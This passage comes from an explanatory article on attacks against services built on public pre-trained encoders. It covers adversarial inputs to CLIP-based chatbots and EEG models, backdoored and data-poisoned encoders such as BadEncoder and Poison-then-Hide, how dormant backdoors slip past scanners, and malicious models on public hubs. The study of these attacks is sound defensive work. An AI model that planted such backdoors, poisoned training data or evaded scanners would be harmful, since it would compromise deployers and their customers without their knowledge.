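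An attacker who wants a chosen answer must tailor the noise to each photograph. When Lei and colleagues used the same noise pattern on every photograph, it produced the target answer in only 9% to 76% of cases on average. Their success rates are hard to compare with those of the 2023 attack because they do not state the value of ε. They report that the changes become noticeable when they give more weight to the attack's success than to image quality.

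### Chatbots that share a vision encoder

This kind of attack also works on chatbots that answer questions about pictures. In *Break the Visual Perception*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2024) found that images altered using the encoder they shared misled several such chatbots, even when the question changed.

Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025) refined this approach in *VEAttack*. They altered pictures using only the vision encoder CLIP ViT-L/14, then tested them on two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and on OpenFlamingo, another open model. The table shows average scores for the three systems.

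| Task | Original images | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing a picture (COCO) | 104.8 | 9.8 | 5.8 |
| Questions about text in a picture (TextVQA) | 33.3 | 12.9 | 8.1 |
| General questions (VQAv2) | 66.2 | 39.5 | 36.3 |
| Whether an object is present (POPE) | 78.1 | 51.9 | 49.0 |

The score for descriptions measures how closely the wording matches captions written by people, and it can exceed 100. At 4/255 it fell by 94.5%, so the descriptions had almost nothing to do with the pictures. The score for general questions fell by only 45%. Mei and colleagues found that the language model attends more to the user's words when it answers a question than when it describes a picture. Some answers, such as the colour of grass, are also easy to guess without the picture, so the remaining score does not show that much visual information survived.

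How well the attack works depends on which part of the encoder's output the system uses. CLIP divides a picture into patches and produces a list of numbers for each, plus one embedding that summarises the whole picture. LLaVA uses the patch outputs. When Mei and colleagues attacked only the summary, the smaller LLaVA model scored 25.5 for descriptions at 4/255, compared with 7.1 when they attacked the patch outputs. A classifier such as the diet app's uses the summary, so images made to mislead a chatbot may not be the most effective against it.

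Mei and colleagues also prove that a shift in the encoder's output must reach the language model if the projector between them is a linear layer with weights W. If Δz is the shift before the projector and Δm the shift after it, then

‖Δm‖ ≥ σ_min(W) · ‖Δz‖,

where σ_min(W) is the smallest factor by which W can stretch a shift. When this factor is above zero, the projector cannot cancel the attack. The proof does not cover the diet app's classifier, which reduces 768 numbers to 101 and so loses some shifts completely. Nor does it show that the language model will change its answer, for which the evidence is the scores in the table.

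Altering the pictures takes little computation. Mei and colleagues normally refined each picture in 100 steps, but ten steps were enough to reduce performance by 84%.

### Brain signals: an attack without a single query

An attacker who knows the task can use a small ε more efficiently. Cong, Liu and Wu (2026) studied this in *SW-ProxyCE* with electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Brain-computer interfaces turn these recordings into commands for a device or information about the wearer's state. Several research groups have published pre-trained EEG encoders, and others can build private models on them.

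Cong and colleagues built private models for three tasks: identifying which of four movements a person is imagining, which of three kinds of emotion they feel while watching a film, and whether they are having a seizure. The attacker had a copy of the public encoder and 20 labelled recordings per class, and never queried the private models.

The labelled recordings give the attacker a rough substitute for h. The attacker computes their embeddings and averages them within each class c to get a typical embedding, or prototype, p_c. A new recording x then gets a score s_c for each class, which is the cosine similarity between its embedding and the prototype. If y is the correct class, the attacker changes the recording so as to increase

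L = −log( exp(s_y) / Σ_c exp(s_c) ),

which makes the correct class look less likely than the others. The push now goes towards the other classes instead of in directions that a classifier might ignore.

EEG embeddings also differ between people and recording sessions for reasons unrelated to the task, and these differences can distort the comparison with the prototypes. The method therefore rescales the embedding so that directions that vary a lot within each class count for less. Twenty examples per class are too few to measure that variation reliably, so the method moves each estimate towards the average. For linear-probing models of imagined movement, tested on people who were not in their training data, the rescaling increased the average accuracy loss from 19 to 27 percentage points.

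Cong and colleagues scaled each electrode's signal to a standard deviation of 1 and set ε to 0.1, so no point in a signal could move by more than a tenth of its standard deviation. In their plots, the altered recording almost covers the original.

The results use balanced accuracy, which is the share of correct answers within each class, averaged over the classes. This matters for seizures because only 9% of the recordings contain one, so a model that never raised an alarm would be right 91% of the time but have a balanced accuracy of 50%. The table gives averages over three general-purpose encoders (LaBraM, Neuro-GPT and CBraMod) and over tests on both familiar and unfamiliar people.

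| Task | Guessing | Linear probing: before → after attack | Full fine-tuning: before → after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined movement | 25% | 48.5% → 11.2% | 52.9% → 33.7% |
| Emotion | 33% | 59.1% → 29.1% | 68.0% → 53.7% |
| Seizure | 50% | 64.3% → 36.2% | 69.6% → 61.0% |

Across the three tasks, balanced accuracy fell by an average of 31.78 points for linear probing and 14.02 for full fine-tuning. All three linear-probing averages ended below chance, so the attack steered the models towards wrong answers.

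Much of the attack's effect comes from knowing the task. Cong and colleagues also tried the method from *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025), which moves the embedding without using labels. It lowered balanced accuracy by an average of 5.93 points, compared with 22.90 for their own method. The main results also understate what the attacker could do, because they come from a single gradient step. Repeated steps lowered average accuracy under attack from 37.5% to 33.7%.

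### Why fine-tuning weakens the attack without ending it

Full fine-tuning replaces f with f′, so the attacker's calculation no longer fits the service exactly. In the soup example, suppose fine-tuning reverses the sign of 10% of the 10,000 weights but leaves the photograph's sum at 0.6. Then 9,000 of the attacker's changes still push the sum down and 1,000 push it up, so the shift is 0.8 instead of 1. The sum falls to −0.2 and the app still answers "salad". If 25% of the signs change, the shift is only 0.5, the sum stays at 0.1 and the attack fails, but the attacker could make it succeed by doubling ε. The attack stops working altogether only when f′ has so little in common with f that the changes cancel out.

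Fine-tuning also moves the decision boundaries. Zhou and colleagues observed that some altered images left their original class on the public encoder but returned to it after fine-tuning, so they tried to push embeddings much further than the nearest boundary.

The EEG results give a rough estimate of how much full fine-tuning protects a model. Fully fine-tuned models lost 20.8 points on average at ε = 0.2, slightly less than the 22.6 points that linear-probing models lost at a quarter of that limit (ε = 0.05). At ε = 0.1, the attack still overturned 28% of the fine-tuned models' initially correct answers, compared with 60% for linear probing.

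MIRepNet, an encoder trained specifically for imagined movement, lacked this protection. Its balanced accuracy fell by 44 and 48 points with linear probing, and by 49 and 60 points with full fine-tuning. Cong and colleagues suggest that specialised training preserves more of the structure that matters for the task, which gives the attacker better prototypes. An encoder already suited to the task may also change little during fine-tuning. Four tests on one encoder are too few to confirm either explanation, and MIRepNet also used different signal processing from the other encoders.

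Studies of images disagree about fine-tuning in a similar way. Lei and colleagues fine-tuned six encoders and still got the target's answer in 84% to 100% of cases on average, which they explain by the encoders' weights barely changing. The encoders had been trained on CIFAR10 and were fine-tuned on STL10, which has mostly the same kinds of animals and vehicles, so there was little new to learn. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* reports that full fine-tuning on the large image collection ImageNet greatly reduced the effect of its attacks, but LoRA, a common form of parameter-efficient fine-tuning, was not enough to stop them.

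The phrase "fully fine-tuned" is therefore a poor guide to a service's exposure, because it doesn't specify how much the weights changed. If a deployer trains briefly on data similar to the encoder's original data, the service's exposure may be close to that in the linear-probing results. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) proposes a defence and assumes that attacks remain effective after fine-tuning.

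### The attacker needs the right encoder

The attacks on chatbots were much weaker when the target used a different encoder. Images computed on CLIP ViT-L/14 reduced the smaller LLaVA model's description score from 115.5 to 3.7 at ε = 8/255. At twice that limit, they reduced Qwen-VL's score only from 138.5 to 131.2 and mPLUG-Owl2's from 132.3 to 124.9. MiniGPT-4's score fell more, from 96.7 to 55.2. Qwen-VL's encoder is a larger CLIP model, so using another CLIP model was not enough for the attack to carry over well.

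*Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) found the same difficulty between CLIP and ALBEF, another model that matches pictures with text. None of the four attacks it compared had a success rate above 8% when carried from CLIP to ALBEF.

Altered inputs carry over more easily between small encoders with a common design. Lei and colleagues computed alterations on one ResNet18 encoder and used them against others trained by different methods on the same photographs. The average success rate was between 56% and 81%, depending on the source encoder, although individual pairs ranged from 4% to nearly 100%. Two encoders from different companies are unlikely to share both architecture and training data, as these did.

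An attacker who does not know which encoder a service uses may also do better by computing altered images on an encoder trained to resist small alterations. Mei and colleagues did this with FARE, a version of CLIP trained in this way. The images reduced MiniGPT-4's score to 8.9 and Qwen-VL's to 101.4, carrying over better than images computed on ordinary CLIP. Mei and colleagues explain that a resistant encoder forces the attacker to find changes that disturb the picture's meaning more deeply, and that other encoders respond to those changes too. Qwen-VL still kept almost three quarters of its score.

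Withholding the encoder's name therefore also gives some protection against this attack. The EEG attack can avoid queries only if the attacker already knows the encoder, and identifying it would probably require some queries.

### Labels and access to the input

The EEG attacker also needs labels that match the task. In the main tests, the 20 recordings per class came from the same dataset as the private model's training data but did not overlap with it. In tests on familiar people, the dataset also included other recordings of the people under attack. An outsider would seldom have data that matched so closely.

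Cong and colleagues therefore ran a harder test for imagined movement, using 74 recordings per class from one person in another dataset, made with different equipment. Accuracy still fell by 16.7 points on average, compared with 20.1 in the corresponding test with 20 recordings per class from the original dataset. So public data from another laboratory can be enough for the attack. The attack is weaker with fewer labelled recordings, and with only one per class, accuracy fell by between 2 and 19 points.

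The attacker also needs the correct class of the recording they want to alter, because the formula for L includes this class as y. Someone attacking a brain-computer interface would therefore need to know, or guess, which movement the wearer was imagining at that moment. The image attacks described above do not need this information.

All these attacks on images and signals also require control over the digital input. A customer who uploads a photograph has that control, but gains nothing by misleading a diet app. An attacker has more reason to try when the answer affects somebody else's decision, for example when an insurer estimates repair costs from a claimant's photographs. To attack an EEG system, someone would have to intercept the signal between the headset and the model. They could then replace the signal completely, so altering it subtly helps only if a person or a program checks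 the recording.

The service may also change the input before encoding it. Cong and colleagues altered the signals after filtering and scaling them, so a real attacker would have to reproduce those steps or find a change that survives them. Photo services often resize and compress uploads, which can remove changes of a few colour levels. Zhou and colleagues tested a related defence by adding random noise to altered images. The noise made their attack only slightly less effective but considerably reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary images.

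### From research models to commercial services

Many of the EEG models were poor even before they were attacked. The seizure detectors built on general-purpose encoders had a balanced accuracy of 54% to 68% on people they had not been trained on, compared with 50% for guessing. A drop from 54% to 34% in one such detector shows that the alteration carries over from the public encoder, but that detector was already too inaccurate for a hospital to rely on.

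The better models are more informative about real products. Only four of the 40 models had a balanced accuracy above 80%, all of them fully fine-tuned and tested on familiar people. The attack reduced them as follows:

- Emotion, LaBraM: from 86.0% to 44.9%
- Emotion, CBraMod: from 87.0% to 72.5%
- Seizure, Neuro-GPT: from 85.5% to 63.4%
- Seizure, CBraMod: from 81.8% to 77.4%

A good model can therefore lose from 4 to 41 points, and the average loss of 14 points for full fine-tuning poorly predicts the loss for any particular model. Neither high accuracy before the attack nor full fine-tuning reliably protected a model.

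The image classifier tests are limited in a different way, because most of the encoders that Zhou, Lei and their colleagues attacked were small networks trained on research datasets and bore little resemblance to the encoders that companies download most. Lei and colleagues' CLIP test is closer to commercial practice, but it still used simple categories and a classifier the researchers built themselves.

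The results for LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo apply most directly to real services, because other groups built and released these systems and the attack used the encoder they contain. A company that offered either system to customers, with the same image processing and no further training, would run essentially the same computation as the experiment. For a closed service whose encoder, image processing and fine-tuning are unknown, these studies show that an attack is possible but give no reliable estimate of how often it would succeed.

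## Encoders that arrive with a hidden backdoor

The attacks in the previous section work against honestly trained encoders. An attacker who plants a backdoor in an encoder before the deployer downloads it can choose the deployed model's answer for any picture that contains the trigger, even if the deployer's own data and training are clean.

### How the backdoor reaches the classifier

Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, presented what they describe as the first backdoor attack on self-supervised learning, the kind of training without human labels that produces most public encoders. Suppose an attacker wants food apps to answer "salad". The attacker finds an ordinary photograph of a salad, r, and retrains a clean encoder f into a backdoored encoder f_b. If x ⊕ e is a picture x with the trigger e pasted onto it, the retraining aims for three properties:

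- f_b(x ⊕ e) ≈ f_b(r), so every picture with the trigger gets nearly the same embedding as the salad;
- f_b(r) ≈ f(r), so the salad keeps its normal embedding and classifiers still recognise it;
- f_b(x) ≈ f(x), so ordinary pictures keep their normal embeddings too.

The deployer of the diet app then trains h on embeddings from f_b. None of its food pictures contains the trigger, so the embeddings are normal and h becomes an ordinary classifier that labels salads correctly. But h sees only embeddings, so if those of the salad and the picture with the trigger are close enough,

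h(f_b(x ⊕ e)) = h(f_b(r)) = "salad".

This is true of any classifier h that recognises the photograph r, so one encoder can compromise every service that includes r's category.

Jia and colleagues wanted the trigger to work and accuracy on ordinary pictures to stay the same. They tested for both by training small classifiers on CLIP's fixed embeddings.

| Task | Accuracy with clean CLIP | Accuracy with backdoored CLIP | Pictures with trigger that got the target answer |
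|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 82.36% | 82.14% | 99.33% |
| Animals and vehicles (STL10) | 97.09% | 96.69% | 99.81% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 70.60% | 70.27% | 99.99% |

The trigger was a white square covering 5% of the picture. On clean CLIP, pictures with the same square got the target answer in only 5% to 21% of cases. The attack also succeeded at least 98.9% of the time on an encoder from Google, and between 95.0% and 99.7% of the time on small encoders the researchers trained. Accuracy on ordinary pictures mostly changed by less than one percentage point. The exception was pictures of house numbers on the small encoders, where accuracy rose by about ten points, probably because the extra training improved the features.

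The attacker has to guess the task, because the deployer's classifier must recognise the reference photograph r. With one photograph of a truck, the attack succeeded 99.73% of the time. With two others that the classifier got wrong, it succeeded 11.64% and 0.23% of the time. Using all three together brought the rate back to 99.24%, so an attacker can compensate for misclassified photographs by using several. Jia and colleagues also planted three backdoors in one encoder, each for a different task, and each worked at least 93% of the time.

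Checking the finished classifiers did not reveal the backdoors. Neural Cleanse, a detector that searches for a small pattern that makes a classifier assign any picture to a given class, flags a classifier when its index exceeds 2, but the three backdoored classifiers scored between 1.25 and 1.94. Another detector, MNTD, was right half the time, which is no better than guessing. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, concludes that defenders need to scan the encoder itself.

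### Altered weights and poisoned web data

BadEncoder requires control over the weights. The attacker may be the publisher or a third party who downloads a clean encoder, alters it and republishes it. *DSBA* (2026) describes a newer attack of this type, with triggers that vary from picture to picture and are meant to survive cropping and colour changes. Both attacks affect only deployers who get their encoder from an untrusted source, so a deployer can avoid them by using an honest publisher's original file, if signatures or hashes confirm that it is authentic.

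Those checks do not protect against data poisoning, in which an honest publisher trains on pictures that an attacker planted on the web. For an encoder like CLIP, the attacker adds the trigger to some pictures and gives them captions that name the target, such as "a photo of a salad". Because training matches pictures to their captions, the encoder learns to associate the trigger with salads. The publisher then unknowingly signs and releases a backdoored file.

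*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) reports that Carlini and Terzis showed in 2022 that poisoning 0.01% of the training pairs was enough to backdoor CLIP. Attacks on classifiers trained with labels generally need to poison 1% to 10% of the data. For CC3M, a public collection of about three million captioned pictures, 0.01% is 300 pairs. For the 400 million pairs used to train OpenAI's CLIP, it would be 40,000.

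Planting that many is feasible because large datasets are often just lists of links. When a website's domain expires, anyone can buy it and serve different pictures at the old addresses. Huang and colleagues cite an estimate that $10 worth of domains could let an attacker control 0.01% of a web-scale dataset.

Poisoning seems harder when the encoder learns from pictures alone. Han, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested such an attack, BASSL, in *Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders*, using more than half of the target class's pictures to plant the backdoor. The trigger produced the target answer in 51% of cases on average, compared with 98% for BadEncoder in the same study. Some of those cases were coincidences, since clean classifiers also gave the target answer for some of these pictures.

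A publisher can look for poisoned pictures before training the final model. Huang and colleagues found that their embeddings lie in unusually sparse neighbourhoods, which an old statistical test for outliers can detect. Let d_k(q) be the distance from picture q's embedding to its k-th nearest neighbour. The test averages over the k nearest neighbours o:

score(q) = (1/k) Σ d_k(q) / d_k(o).

If q's distance is 0.6 and each neighbour's is 0.2, the score is 3. A picture in an evenly filled region scores about 1. This kind of test can clean a dataset the size of CC3M in 15 minutes on four high-end graphics processors.

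Huang and colleagues also ran their detectors on CC3M without poisoning it, and found an unintentional backdoor. The pattern was already in the dataset, and a popular model from OpenCLIP, an open-source project that trains CLIP-style encoders, had learned it. A backdoor can therefore arise without an attacker, although someone would have to discover the trigger to exploit it. Deployers can seldom run this test, because most downloads are now of models whose training data is unavailable.

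### A backdoor that fine-tuning activates

Full fine-tuning often overwrites a planted backdoor. In one earlier attack, the success rate fell from 99% to 0% when the deployer trained every layer. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) presents a backdoor designed for full fine-tuning. It is meant to be dormant in the released file and become active when the deployer fine-tunes the encoder on clean data.

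The attacker collects pictures similar to those the deployer is likely to use and simulates fine-tuning on them to choose a faint pattern that should work after fine-tuning. The attacker then plants the backdoor and trains the encoder further until the pattern no longer produces the target answer. The service will run f_b′, the encoder after the deployer's fine-tuning. A test of the downloaded encoder, f_b, can miss the backdoor because the harmful behaviour depends partly on that later fine-tuning.

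The table shows how often the pattern produced the target answer, averaged over repeated runs. The aerial photographs fall into 45 categories and the target was "parking lot". The tissue samples come from the lymph nodes of breast cancer patients and the target was "no tumor".

| Encoder and task | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Ordinary accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, aerial photographs | 0.01% | 87.05% | 92.87% |
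| CLIP, aerial photographs | 6.11% | 60.41% | 95.10% |
| ResNet-50, tissue samples | 57.63% | 97.78% | 99.15% |
| CLIP, tissue samples | 12.90% | 73.30% | 99.27% |
| ResNet-18, house numbers | 7.24% | 54.10% | 97.37% |

The rise from 0.01% to 87.05% is less informative than it looks, because the ResNet-50 model could not do the task before fine-tuning. It classified only 2.09% of ordinary aerial photographs correctly, about as many as guessing among 45 categories would. Its low initial rate for "parking lot" therefore doesn't prove that its embeddings conceal the trigger. The scanner results below are more direct evidence.

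The tissue figures are also inflated, because many samples have no tumour and get the target answer anyway. Jin and colleagues therefore also reported a stricter rate, which counts only pictures that changed to the target answer from a different one. On samples from a hospital that was not in the fine-tuning data, this rate was 72% for ResNet-50 and 40% for DINOv2, an encoder from Meta.

As with BadEncoder, the attacker must anticipate the task. The backdoor carried over from one collection of aerial photographs to another, with a stricter success rate of 87% for ResNet-50 and 49% for CLIP. It did not carry over from photographed house numbers to handwritten digits, where the rate was 0.04%, even though both have the same ten categories. But the attacker does not need much data. With 3,000 pictures of house numbers, the attack succeeded 55% of the time against a deployer who fine-tuned on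 about 200 times as many. It also succeeded 55% of the time in a single test with parameter-efficient fine-tuning (LoRA).

Jin and colleagues do not claim to know why clean training reactivates the backdoor, but they found that it survived better when the encoder had also learned the legitimate task well during poisoning. This may be because the backdoor then relies on features that the deployer's training preserves.

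### What scanners can find

DECREE, a scanner for encoders, looks for the effect that BadEncoder depends on. It searches for a pattern that gives very different pictures nearly the same embedding when pasted onto them, and tries to make the pasted area as small as possible. Almost any encoder will give similar embeddings if the pattern covers the whole picture, so only a small pattern is suspicious. In the version that Jin and colleagues used, DECREE raises an alarm if

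(area of the pattern) / (area of the picture) < 0.10.

They ran DECREE and Neural Cleanse on ResNet-50 models for the aerial photographs:

| Scanner | Clean models flagged | Backdoored, before fine-tuning | Backdoored, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0 of 10 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| DECREE | 0 of 10 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Neural Cleanse flagged only one model, and the true target was not among the five classes it ranked as most suspicious. The test covered so few models that the true detection rate for dormant backdoors could still be as high as 45%, and the false-alarm rate as high as 26%.

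Dormancy cannot be the only reason for these failures, because DECREE also missed the backdoor after fine-tuning, when the backdoor worked 87% of the time. The trigger's shape probably matters too, because DECREE searches for a small patch, while this trigger is a faint pattern that can spread over the whole picture and changes each colour value by at most 8/255. A deployer who repeats the scan after fine-tuning therefore needs a scanner that can also find faint, widespread triggers.

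*CLIP-Inspector* (2026), a more specialised scanner that works only for CLIP, did much better. It reconstructs a possible trigger for each class without pictures from the deployer's task. Its designers built it for a different threat, in which a contractor adapts CLIP to a task by tuning its text prompts and leaves the encoders unchanged. Jin and colleagues adapted it to fully fine-tuned models, and it flagged all five backdoored CLIP models they tried. Repairing the models with the reconstructed triggers reduced the attack's success to 2.15%, about the rate expected by chance with 45 categories, and kept accuracy at 95.07%. They did not test it on clean CLIP models, so its false-alarm rate in this setting is unknown.

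### Removing a backdoor

Han and colleagues proposed MIMIC, which trains a replacement encoder instead of repairing the suspicious one. The replacement starts from random weights and learns to imitate the suspicious encoder on a small set of clean pictures. These pictures don't contain the trigger, so the replacement should learn mainly the normal behaviour.

Imitating the final embeddings was not enough, as 69% of attacks still succeeded in one test. MIMIC therefore also makes the replacement's inner layers respond to the same parts of a picture as the original's. It decides how much each layer should count by estimating the mutual information between the layer's output X and the final embedding Z on clean pictures:

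I(X; Z) = H(X) − H(X | Z),

where H(X) is the uncertainty about X, and H(X | Z) is the uncertainty that remains once Z is known. Layers that share more information with the embedding count for more.

MIMIC reduced BadEncoder's average success from 97.7% to 8.1% using 2,000 clean pictures, 4% of the pre-training data. Average accuracy rose from 76.3% to 76.8%, because gains of about seven points on the two house-number tasks outweighed losses of two to four points on the other four. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same pictures reduced the attack's success to 17.5% and accuracy to 68.2%.

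These were small encoders trained on research datasets. For OpenAI's CLIP, 4% of the training data would be 16 million pictures, and most deployers could not afford to train a replacement on that scale. This experiment does not show whether a much smaller share would be enough for a large encoder.

Removal was less successful against Poison-then-Hide, because the backdoor tended to return when the deployer trained the model again. Jin and colleagues used a version of MIMIC that guides the suspicious encoder with a clean reference encoder. On an already fine-tuned model, it reduced the attack's success rate from 87% to 0.3%, but further training raised it to 7%. When they applied it to the dormant model, the attack succeeded 20% of the time after fine-tuning. However, a deployer who had a clean encoder would use it instead of repairing the suspicious one. With a less reliable reference, made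 by pruning the suspicious model, the final success rates were 25% instead of 7% for the fine-tuned model and 47% instead of 20% for the dormant one.

Fine-Pruning, which disables parts of the network that ordinary pictures hardly activate, had a similar problem. On an already fine-tuned model, it reduced the attack's success rate from 87% to 20% but also reduced accuracy from 93% to 62%. Further training restored the accuracy, but the attack's success rate rose to 48%. MARTINI, a 2026 method, left the success rate at 81.5% after further training. A deployer who cleans an encoder should therefore retest it after every later round of training.

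### Checking each picture as it arrives

Some newer defences examine the pictures customers send and leave the encoder unchanged. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) justifies this approach by noting that defenders of systems built on frozen CLIP often lack the weights or clean test pictures. A deployer who downloaded CLIP has the weights but may still lack suitable clean data.

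In *The Platonic Defense*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) compare the suspicious encoder's embedding of a picture with those from trusted public encoders. Large encoders trained independently tend to agree on which pictures are similar, so if the trusted encoders place a picture among the burgers and the suspicious one places it among the salads, something is probably wrong. Embeddings from different encoders are not directly comparable, so they train a small network to score how well the embeddings fit together. They train it on clean pictures, with embeddings of the same picture as matches and embeddings of different pictures as mismatches, and need no labels or examples of the attack. A related network can replace a suspicious embedding with one that fits the trusted encoders.

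They prove that, for an ideal score E where higher means a worse fit,

average E(mismatched) − average E(matched) ≥ I(Z_s; Z_r),

where Z_s is the suspicious encoder's embedding and Z_r stands for the trusted ones. The more information the encoders share, the easier it is to tell matches from mismatches. But the proof concerns randomly mismatched pictures, which a real trigger may only resemble. The method also assumes that the trusted encoders are clean. If they learned the same backdoor from the same poisoned web data, all of them might agree on the wrong answer. Running them on every picture costs extra computation, and a deployer who trusts CLIP might do better to build on CLIP. The defence makes more sense when the suspicious encoder has a specialised ability that the trusted ones lack.

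Other methods need less preparation. *DEFUSE* (2026) uses public image generators to reconstruct a picture from its embedding, then checks whether the reconstruction's content matches the original's. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) needs only the picture and the encoder. The paper warns that detectors that rely on extra data are very sensitive to how closely that data resembles the encoder's training data, which a deployer often does not know.

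False alarms can make such filters useless. Jin and colleagues found that DeDe, a 2025 filter that also works by reconstruction, rejected 79% of clean pictures for ResNet-50 and 89% for CLIP. Even a 1% false-alarm rate can be too high when triggers are rare. If ten of 100,000 uploads contained a trigger, the filter would reject about 1,000 clean uploads, and nearly all its alarms would be false.

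### Backdoors that leak the fine-tuning data

Tampered weights can also expose the deployer's training data, even if the model gives no wrong answers. In 2024, Feng and Tramèr altered pre-trained models so that an attacker could reconstruct individual fine-tuning examples.

The principle follows from how training changes a network. Consider a unit that computes w · x + b and passes the result on only if it is positive. Suppose the attacker has set w and b so that just one training example x activates it. A training step with learning rate η then changes the weights by

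Δw = −η g x and Δb = −η g,

where g measures how strongly the unit's output affects the error. Dividing one by the other gives

Δw / Δb = x.

The attacker knows the original w and b, so anyone who shares the fine-tuned weights with them also reveals x. In practice, the attacker must also prevent later training steps from overwriting the stored example. If the unit is deep inside the network, x is an intermediate result, and the attacker still has to recover the picture from it.

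A deployer that publishes its fine-tuned encoder on a hub takes the largest risk. Keeping the weights private prevents attackers from reading stored training examples directly from them, although the service's answers may still reveal something about the training data. Linear probing does not change the encoder's weights, so the encoder cannot store examples in this way.

### Evidence from outside the laboratory

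None of these studies reports a backdoored encoder in a commercial service. Jia, Han, Jin and their colleagues planted the backdoors they tested, so their success rates show what such an encoder can do but not how many are in use. The closest real case is the OpenCLIP model that learned an unintentional backdoor from CC3M. It shows that a public encoder can pick up a backdoor from web data and become popular before anyone notices.

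A lack of reported attacks would be weak evidence that none exist. A backdoored service works normally for ordinary customers, and a deployer who saw one odd answer would probably dismiss it as a routine mistake. Scanners could also miss most backdoors. If a scanner detected 10% of them, for example, ten backdoored encoders would have a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of all passing.

There are still reasons to think that deliberate tampering with weights is uncommon. An attacker has to persuade deployers to use the altered file, and most downloads go to a few well-known models. Attackers can also mislead services that use an unmodified encoder by altering the inputs, which takes no advance tampering. These reasons are less reassuring about poisoned web data, because the large, popular encoders that deployers trust most are often trained on web data.

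## Risks in downloading a model from a public hub

A backdoor in the weights changes a service's answers, but other flaws in a download can give an attacker control of the computer that loads it, before the encoder processes any images.

The deployer of the diet app loads CLIP with a line of Python that contains the name openai/clip-vit-large-patch14. A library on the deployer's machine sends this name to Hugging Face, downloads a configuration file and the weights, builds the network that the file describes, and loads the weights into it. This process runs with the permissions of the user who started it, so any harmful code it runs can read the files, passwords and customer data that the user can read. An attacker can interfere through the account name, the files in the repository, the library or the hub itself.

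### The account name

The part of a model's name before the slash is the account that uploaded the model. The account's owner chooses the part after the slash, so anyone can give a model the same name as a well-known one and publish it under a plausible account.

OpenAI released a model called Privacy Filter in April 2026 as openai/privacy-filter. On 7 May, the security company HiddenLayer found a fake, Open-OSS/privacy-filter, among Hugging Face's top trending repositories (*Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"*, 2026). The attacker had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and added an instruction to download the repository and run a script. The script ran decoy code that looked like a model loading, then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site. On Windows, this command installed a program that steals browser passwords, login cookies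 and cryptocurrency wallets. On Linux and macOS, it failed silently. Because the command was stored on another site, the attacker could change it without editing the repository.

The hub showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes for the repository in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers both numbers almost certainly inflated. The downloads would average nearly four per second, and 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the repository had names in one of two patterns that looked automatically generated. Nobody has published a count of the people who ran the script. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it.

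The genuine Privacy Filter finds and redacts personal data in text, according to The Hacker News (2026). OpenAI released it as a finished tool for one task, not as a general encoder for others to build on. The same attack would work with an encoder, because the harmful part was a script stored beside the model.

A correct name can also later lead to the wrong model. If a publisher deletes its account, someone else may be able to register the account name and upload a different model at the old address. Programs that still use that address then download the new model. In 2025, Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that this affects cloud providers too. Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry offered Hugging Face models in their own catalogues and identified them by name. The researchers registered abandoned account names that the catalogues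 still listed, uploaded models containing their own code, and ran that code by deploying the models from the catalogues. Google has since begun scanning its catalogue daily for abandoned models. A deployer who picks a model from a cloud catalogue therefore depends on the provider to notice when an account changes hands.

Apps hosted on the hub had a related fault. Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026) found in *Your Space is My Zone* that Hugging Face made each app's web address by replacing the slash in its name with a hyphen, so user/app-name and user-app/name got the same address. An attacker could use this to put harmful content into other websites that embed the app. This matters to companies that embed someone else's hosted model instead of downloading it.

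### The repository's files

A model repository can contain programs and instructions as well as weights. Even loading the weights may run code. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, traditionally saved weights in Python's pickle format. A pickle is a list of instructions for rebuilding Python objects, which can include calls to functions. Loading the file carries out these instructions, so an attacker can add a call that runs a command on the victim's computer.

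Such an attack can require only one small file. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026) describes a case from March 2026 in which a repository that supposedly held a language model contained only a 10.2 KB pickle, which gave the attacker remote control of the machine. The repository had 108 downloads in three days. Every scanner on the hub either found no issue or had not yet finished, apparently because the file used an old PyTorch format that scanners handle badly.

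Scanners also miss harmful pickles in more common formats. Picklescan, one of the tools Hugging Face uses, compares the functions in a pickle with a list of dangerous ones. ReversingLabs reports that researchers at another company, Checkmarx, found functions that could run code but were not on the list. Picklescan also could not scan broken pickle files properly. A broken file can still do harm, because Python carries out the instructions in order and may reach the harmful one before the fault.

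Weights-only formats avoid this problem by leaving out instructions altogether. The best known is safetensors. The file starts with a header that gives the dimensions, number type and position of each table of weights, and the rest is plain numbers. The diet app's classifier has a table of 101 × 768 weights. At four bytes per number, the table takes up

101 × 768 × 4 = 310,272 bytes,

and the loader simply copies those bytes into memory. For older files, PyTorch has a setting called weights_only, which restricts a pickle to the operations needed to rebuild weights. The setting has been on by default since version 2.6.

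Neither measure helps if the repository contains a program that runs before the weights load. Some models use a design the standard library does not include, so their configuration file points to Python files in the repository that build the network. The library runs these files only if the user turns on the trust_remote_code setting.

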